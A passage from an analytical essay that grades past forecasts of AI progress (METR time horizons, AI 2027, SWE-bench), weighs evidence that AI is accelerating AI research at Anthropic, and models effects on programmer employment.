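| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | An 8-hour horizon is possible by August 2025 | About 2 h 17 min | Too fast |
| METR | March 2025 | Week-long tasks in two to four years | A 40-hour horizon after 18 months | Too slow |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
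| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Faster-than-exponential growth in the 80% horizon | 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, 0.66 times that of their published curve | About right, or too fast |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | The horizon doubles every 170 days for two years | About every 110 days up to September 2026 | Too slow |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents need a decade to work | Coding agents worked from December 2025, in his view | Too slow for coding |
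| Cotra | January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 40 hours by September | Too slow |

### METR's extrapolation

In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to a 40-hour work week would take 5.3 doublings, or 37 months, reaching it in spring 2028. METR gave a range of two to four years, or March 2027 to March 2029. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, six months before that range began.

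The error was obvious well before then. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in a note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have made them 2.4 times as long.

Someone who read METR's whole announcement could still have made a much better forecast than from the seven-month doubling time alone. METR was fairly confident only that horizons would double between one and four times a year, and the latest estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, falls within that range at 3.3 doublings a year. METR also warned that the trend since 2024 might be a better guide, and that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data would bring forward its forecast for month-long tasks by about two and a half years.

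Even if experts overestimated the task times and GPT-6 Astra's real horizon was only 20 hours, the seven-month trend would have predicted that horizon for August 2027, eleven months late. The trend would probably still be too slow after any plausible correction.

### A trend fitted to earlier models only

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) back-tested a forecast in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper mainly about whether companies will build software instead of buying it. Using horizons from METR's revised suite, they fitted an exponential trend to the leading models of 2023 and 2024, extended it, and compared it with the eight leading models that came later.

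All eight measured horizons were longer than predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. That is about eight months of progress at the pace Malo and colleagues estimate for the whole period since 2023, one doubling every 129 days.

All eight misses should count as one surprise, because once growth speeds up, every later model will be above a line fitted to earlier ones. Nobody could have run this exact test in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet revised its tasks. The revision alone widened the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5 by a factor of 2.4, so the miss might have been much smaller on the tasks that existed at the time. Malo and colleagues list the choice of models and changes in the task mix as limitations.

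Their paper also projected when models would reach a 40-hour horizon, using METR's data for models released up to April 2026 and leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours. The trend since 2023 gave a date around December 2026, and the trend since 2019 gave November 2027. They published the paper in October 2026, and in November METR reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 40 hours. Counting from the model's release, the first projection was about three months too late and the second was 14 months too late.

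Using the most recent data does not always produce a good forecast. The back-test fitted a line to the latest two years available at the start of 2025, and its forecast was far off. Recent data did better in 2026 because the faster growth continued, which nobody could have predicted from the chart.

### AI 2027 on SWE-bench

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project compares this prediction with Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, so models made about a fifth of the expected gain. The best reported score was still 80.9% in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so the forecast was roughly eight or nine months too early.

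The survey's median was also too high, but its respondents didn't overestimate every score. On RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, they forecast 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI reports that some respondents doubted companies would publish high scores on Cybench because these might draw attention to how dangerous their models were.

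For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they are off the bottom of the range. Epoch AI thought this reasoning was sound and was slightly puzzled that the forecasts were too high. The test itself may be part of the reason. OpenAI's later audit implied that a model that solved all the fair tasks and no others would score about 84%, so people who forecast 85% or 88% were predicting near-perfect performance, perhaps without realising it.

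### AI 2027's curve

*AI 2027* forecast that the horizon would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. It used this forecast to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", which its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 at a steady rate. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. By month 40, the formula gives an infinite horizon, while steady growth gives about a thousandfold increase. In the first year, the two curves are too close to tell apart using METR's noisy estimates.

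The grade of 1.04 means that in 2025 the 80% horizon grew at almost exactly the pace of a central trajectory from the forecast's own model, one that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. It doesn't show that doublings will keep getting shorter, so it is weaker support for the scenario than it looks. The grade of 0.66 compares the same horizons with the published curve, which AI Futures Project says contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only that curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast they received.

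### One scenario, many grades

AI Futures Project estimated that, across all its quantitative predictions, reality had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The forecast for uplift in AI research got an especially low grade, 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the level of uplift rather than of its growth. Suppose forecasters predict that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and later decide that it rose from 1.1 to 1.25. Uplift grew half as much as they expected, but measured from the old starting point of 1.2, it gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, which is 17%.

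*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable. It found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, only weeks late. One of the results it counts is a computer-use score from an agent that made ten attempts and picked the best. The forecast should have specified beforehand whether such a score would count.

Lifland and colleagues' grades for their *AI 2027* scenario also rose over time. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by more than the scenario had predicted for that date, putting reality five months ahead on this measure. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast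 had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

That last grade relies heavily on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than the SWE-bench result. Still, the part of the scenario that looked most overstated in February may prove too cautious.

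### Greenblatt's two errors

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year on programming tasks that are easy to check. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and training much larger models. If both had worked well, he thought, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

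Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had not made the jump that had seemed possible. He also noted that the data fitted a one-off bump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the old average. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

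At that rate, the horizon would have reached one week of work in about July 2027 and two weeks around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached the one-week horizon ten months sooner. If METR's central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is right, even the eight-hour horizon came only about six months after the date Greenblatt had thought possible.

In 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, higher than before he lowered it. The August reduction had been a reasonable response to a disappointing model, but for coding it moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

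Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lengthened their timelines over 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that agentic coding had moved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's figure in November was 3.6 months.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

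When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was Opus 4.5's, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. It is too early to judge that forecast, but it may be slightly too high, since a doubling every 3.6 months would take GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours to about 85 by then.

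Another forecast in the same January list, from Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was much better. She expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, close to its recent rate of 15.5 points a year. By early September that rate implied about 164, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as Epoch AI had found, a 15-point rise would have meant three doublings, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 39 hours. Her index forecast therefore implied a much longer horizon than the one she predicted directly.

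### Extrapolation and judgement

Cotra's judgement can be compared fairly directly with extrapolation. For early September 2026, METR's 196-day doubling time since 2019 gives a horizon of 13 hours, and the 109-day doubling time it estimated for models since 2024 gives 29 hours. The measured horizon was about 40 hours. Her forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend, but extending the recent trend would have been more accurate still.

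Greenblatt's figure of 170 days was likewise a compromise between the pace of 2025 and the slower pace before it. In both cases the forecaster mostly had to judge how much weight to give the recent data, and gave it too little. This is some evidence for trusting the recent trend, but not evidence that a formula forecasts better than a person, because a person still has to choose where the trend starts.

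Formulas did very well at the easier task of estimating an existing model's horizon from its scores on other tests. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before METR had measured it, using the relationship between capability scores and horizons across 14 earlier reasoning models. METR later estimated 17.4 hours, though it considers anything above 16 unreliable. The task was easier because Donahue didn't have to guess how good next year's models would be.

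### The sceptic and the engineer

When an interviewer asked Karpathy what would take a decade, he answered, "Actually making it work." By his own account, coding agents basically worked two months later. As a forecast about programming, his answer was the largest error in the table.

Karpathy's forecast wasn't only about programming. If "working" means that an agent can take over an employee's job, the decade has nine years left, and none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work in November 2026 met its standard for staff. Karpathy never gave a number or a test, so his supporters and critics can both say the result supports them.

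Dogan's forecast has a different weakness. She described it in 2026, after Claude Code had impressed her, and people tend to remember their old expectations as further off than they were. "Entire codebases" is also vague, since Claude Code built her a toy version. I would treat it as a sign of how the change felt to an experienced engineer, not as a forecast missed by three years.

### Right about the benchmark, wrong about the effects

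In March 2025, METR forecast that if the trend continued, "generalist autonomous agents" would be capable of a wide range of week-long tasks. The time horizon reached that length sooner than forecast, but agents with that general ability haven't arrived. When OpenAI's researchers delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks to its agents in October 2026, the agents completed only 35% without someone stepping in.

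The survey's respondents were close on most of the benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but even with the corrected $6.4 billion and the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

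Cotra made the same two mistakes for 2025: most of the benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, and the revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. Benchmarks ran ahead of productivity that year but not of sales, perhaps because companies will pay for a tool long before anyone can show that it saves time.

A forecast can also come true but matter less than expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links this claim to a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because the extra code had to wait for people to review it. AI could therefore write 90% of code with little change in the amount of usable software.

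AI can be slow to take on some tasks for no obvious technical reason. In January, Cotra thought it about 80% likely that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake. In August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that each part of the job seemed within reach, but that she knew of no clear case of an AI doing all of it. By then several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving the kind of problem that had defeated them the year before. Across her ten task forecasts, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner than she had predicted, but she noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

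### How many independent cases

Many of the table's nine rows rely on the same evidence. Five concern METR's time horizon, as does the back-test, two concern SWE-bench Verified, and the other two rely on one person's account of their own experience. If the new long tasks exaggerate the 2026 horizons, the "too slow" verdicts on METR, Greenblatt and Cotra all weaken. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were 20 hours, Greenblatt's forecast would be about five months late instead of ten, and Cotra's median would look quite good.

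The forecasters weren't independent of one another either. Cotra came third in the survey and now works at METR, FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project helped write up the survey. They had read much of the same evidence and often one another's posts, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

All three clear overestimates in the table were about 2025, whereas the forecasts by METR, Greenblatt and Cotra that ran into 2026 underestimated progress. A forecaster who learned from the first group to expect less would have done worse on the second, as Greenblatt did. Perhaps three distinct surprises explain these errors: SWE-bench scores stalled in mid-2025, AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold that year, and time horizons kept doubling at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025. Three cases are too few to estimate the size or direction of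 the next forecast's error.

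## How far the trend can be extended

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Reaching 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, would take log₂(167) = 7.4 more doublings. That is 52 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 27 months at its latest estimate of 3.6 months. Models would reach that horizon in June 2029 at the original rate, or in May 2027 at the latest one.

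Models have already covered most of the distance to a one-month horizon. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, 2.1 doublings remain. But few people would hand over a month's work with only a 50% chance of success, and the 40-hour figure comes from a benchmark. The next table keeps the one-month target and changes the starting point.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
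|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 2.1 | April 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| 8 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success) | 4.4 | December 2027 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 2.2 hours (delegated work, 50% success) | 6.2 | August 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 16 minutes (delegated work, 80% success) | 9.3 | July 2029 | August 2030 | March 2032 |

The second row uses an assumed 80% horizon of one fifth of the 50% horizon, which was roughly the ratio for earlier models. The last two rows start from the horizons implied by OpenAI's October records of what its researchers delegate. Those horizons are rough, especially at 80%.

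An error in the starting point shifts every forecast date by the same number of doublings. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon was 20 hours, every later milestone comes one doubling later. An error in the doubling time matters more for more distant targets. The fastest and slowest rates give dates seven months apart in the first row and 32 months apart in the last.

### What drives the growth

AI companies have improved models by using more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and by finding algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks depends on both, since it needs a lot of compute and researchers had to work out how to do it effectively.

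Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in one formula:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

A method that reaches the same result with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Cotra estimates that for better algorithms alone to double the overall pace of progress, the multipliers would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Her estimate implies that algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress and compute supplies the rest. If compute's share is c, algorithms must speed up by a factor of (2 − c) ÷ (1 − c) to double the total, which equals 2.5 when c is a third and 3 when c is a half.

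Suppose the time horizon grows in step with effective compute and doubles every 3.6 months. If compute then grew half as fast and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen to 4.3 to 4.8 months. If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be 5.4 to 7.2 months. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

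### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that growth is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

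METR estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most of the team, but not all, reached this conclusion.

The published part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison included models that were never released, each dated by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

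That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make the later period look faster.

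The trend looks very different when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate. The internal models released to staff since then make a lasting change more plausible. People outside Anthropic can't run those models, and METR didn't ask to, so this evidence consists of scores that Anthropic measured itself.

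METR's horizon measurements don't show a comparable speed-up. If the doubling time had halved from 3.6 to 1.8 months when Opus 4.5 came out, the best model of September 2026 would have had a horizon of nearly 200 hours, but METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. Both results could be right, since GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model and METR's estimate for Anthropic includes models that nobody outside the company has used. Still, a forecaster who halves the doubling time because of the Anthropic assessment is assuming much faster growth than METR has measured on its tasks.

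### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors besides AI played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor (Brinsa reports both views).

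Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic was entitled to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because it has a record of publishing results that AI companies would not have chosen, but it is still the judgement of a few people.

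Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two, setting a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was not yet that large. The private version of its Risk Report put it just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress, but Cotra thinks METR's assessment shows that it already had.

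### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, guesses that it takes about ten times as much research labour. Algorithms are only one of the two sources of growth, so they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Her guess is higher because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace.

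In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In METR's earlier trial, programmers thought they were faster when they were slower.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach if AI helps with only part of the job. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the overall speed. Kwa applies this kind of model to Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI must also speed up reading, planning and choosing experiments, and models have so far been weaker at judgement than at coding.

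Her answer also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Under that assumption, labour has to rise about sixfold to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, but if labour has a weight of only 30%, it has to rise 21-fold. If AI made researchers three times as fast, her formulas would give overall progress of about 1.4 to 1.5 times the old rate. That is within the range METR would not have found surprising, and it seems at least as believable as an emoji-based estimate of a twelvefold speed-up.

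### Whether the loop can feed itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Sceptics of a runaway loop often reply that AI can't make better computer chips fast enough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, answers that better software could make AI far more capable on existing chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a model that can design and build its successor without people. It says that the company hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

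Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. One is that AI will soon automate AI research completely. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once it does, even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first and only moderately support the second, which depends on three links in the loop:

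- Better models have to supply more research labour. A moderate rise in capability recently produced a large increase in labour, so Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- More labour has to produce more total research effort, even though experiments need compute. Progress has roughly doubled without compute growing any faster, which counts against the view that compute strictly limits research. It says little about whether compute will become the limit later, which Davidson always found the more plausible worry.
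- More research effort has to produce better models. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, so effort may have bought more than expected, though only slightly more if AI labour caused most of the speed-up.

The recent speed-up is evidence for either the first link or the third. If AI didn't cause it, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which strengthens the third link. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not sustain itself. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

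Tadepalli (2026) tried to quantify the loop in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published nine days before METR's work. In this model, AI progress helps research by raising the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) and by getting more research out of each unit of compute on tasks AI already does (efficiency). The slower of the two sets the pace of research, because if capability lags, the tasks left to human researchers hold up progress, and if efficiency lags, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more and more tasks.

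Each has a rate of return, which for efficiency is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1, because the added labour more than makes up for the extra effort needed, and eventually slows if the return is below 1.

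Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, acceleration sustains itself 49% of the time. It never does so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but does so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would improve this forecast more than another year of time-horizon data.

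The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out the limits that available compute puts on training and experiments. It also assumes that each return stays constant as AI improves, which nobody has had a chance to test.

### Forecasts for 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

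METR's assessment influenced them most. They took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They then extended several trends.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
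| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming the loop sustains itself | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use data from one company, several use METR's estimate, and one assumes something that Davidson considers undecided. The full model also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues require it to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusions.

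Three months earlier, in August, the same people's forecasts had differed widely. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI, which is an easier milestone. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. They had begun to rely less on the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon that milestone requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

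Kokotajlo's own requirement shows how uncertain this is. In April he cut it from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, AI Futures Project reported. Going from 8 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach the one-year horizon in January 2029 and the old requirement less than six months later. But his median was November 2027, more than a year before even the earlier of those dates. A 2027 forecast therefore depends on the trend speeding up, or on the milestone needing a much shorter horizon than he thought in April.

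In August the group preferred to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives programmers. They assumed that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift is twofold now, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the uplift will be 20-fold at the milestone. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The target is easier to define than a horizon, but the twofold starting point comes partly from staff surveys, and nobody has yet run a trial that could confirm it.

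Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in how quickly doubling times shrink or grow can shift forecast dates a lot. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, eight doublings take 29 months at a steady rate, about 20 if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 34 if each takes 5% more.

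### Compute, money and slow feedback

Training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate unless companies can keep paying for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose share of the total grew, and Todd asks whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year at that size.

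Even if growth fell back to its 2024 rate, revenue would more than triple in a year. That would still pay for a lot of chips, so limits on money seem more likely to slow growth in a year or two than to stop it suddenly. In February, AI Futures Project already expected growth in both training compute and the human workforce to slow, before counting any help from AI.

Reinforcement learning may also have provided gains that companies can't repeat. If it uses 1% of a company's training compute, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress would then slow towards the rate at which companies can buy chips or improve their methods. This is a good reason to expect an eventual slowdown, but it doesn't help much in predicting when. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no sign that these gains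 had run out by September.

Longer tasks also slow training. An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a one-hour task in 12 minutes, so one copy can attempt 120 in a day. A one-month task, about 167 working hours, takes it 33 hours. Companies can run thousands of copies at once, but each attempt at the month-long task costs 167 times as much and still yields only one result, unless researchers find ways to reward progress along the way. Models might also learn long tasks by practicing short ones. The tasks they can complete have grown from minutes to days long, which suggests that they already do this to a fair extent.

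Feedback from outside the computer is the hardest to speed up. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's argument that developers of products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to wait for failures in real conditions before they can learn from them, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. A sorting program doesn't need this wait, but a billing system does because its worst mistakes may appear only when customers use it. So does a research agent that picks the experiments worth running.

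METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that statement is redacted. The statement also covers just one year, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that money or slow feedback will start to matter in 2028.

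### A more cautious panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 panel gave longer timelines than the AI Futures Project. But it answered a broader question than when AI will take over AI research, and did so before METR's assessment and GPT-6 Astra. It would probably give earlier dates today.

Broader forecasts depend more on whether skill at checkable work spreads to other kinds of work, and the evidence from the autumn is mostly about checkable work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and that some people see AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software.

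### Using the trend in a forecast

For programming tasks whose solutions a program can check, extending the recent trend by about a year is reasonable. The following rules would prevent most of the common mistakes.

- Fix the success rate and the kind of task before calculating a date. "Month-long tasks by April 2027" and "month-long tasks by March 2032" both come from the table at the start of this section.
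- Calculate the date with at least two doubling times. For the next year, 3.6 months deserves the most weight, because forecasters who blended in the slower long-run rate did worse in 2026. Beyond two years, the slower rates deserve nearly as much weight, since the fast trend is itself less than three years old.
- Don't add the speed-up from AI research on top of the latest doubling time without saying so. AI was already helping to build the models of September 2026, so the 3.6 months include that help. Only further acceleration is extra.
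- For a forecast about jobs or products, start from records of real work, and allow separate time for review and adoption.
- Treat a horizon above 40 hours as a label for "better than GPT-6 Astra" until METR has timed more people on long tasks. A month-long horizon estimated from guessed task times could easily be off by a factor of two.
- Decide in advance what result would change the forecast. By April 2027, a 3.6-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 167 hours and a seven-month doubling time predicts 83, which METR's measurements could hardly distinguish. By September 2027 the predictions are about 400 and 130 hours, and a model near either figure would be real evidence.

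## What the trend means for programmers' jobs

If the recent trend continues, agents could complete month-long programming tasks in 2027. Employers might still want more programmers than they have today, because programmers do more than write code and customers may buy more software when it gets cheaper.

### When writing code costs nothing

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them (40%) writing code. The programmer spends the other 24 finding out what people want, planning, reviewing colleagues' work and keeping old systems running. If writing code took no time, the same work would take 24 hours, so the programmer could produce at most 40 ÷ 24 = 1.67 times as much. If checking code written by agents added four hours, the limit would be 40 ÷ 28 = 1.43 times as much.

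The number of programmers employers want then depends on how much more software people buy at a lower price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, ε. With a constant elasticity, halving the price multiplies the amount people buy by 2^ε. If the labour needed per unit of software also halves, employment changes by a factor of

2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

If output per programmer doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much software and employment falls to 0.71 times its old level. At an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. More generally, if output per programmer rises k-fold, employment is multiplied by k^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. The table starts from 100 programmers.

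| Share of the job that becomes free | Output per programmer | Programmers at ε = 0.5 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 times | 77 | 100 | 129 |
| 50% | 2 times | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 70% | 3.33 times | 55 | 100 | 183 |

Better models move employment further from 100, but whether it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand. The formula no longer applies if models can do the whole job, because extra demand for software then creates no work for programmers.

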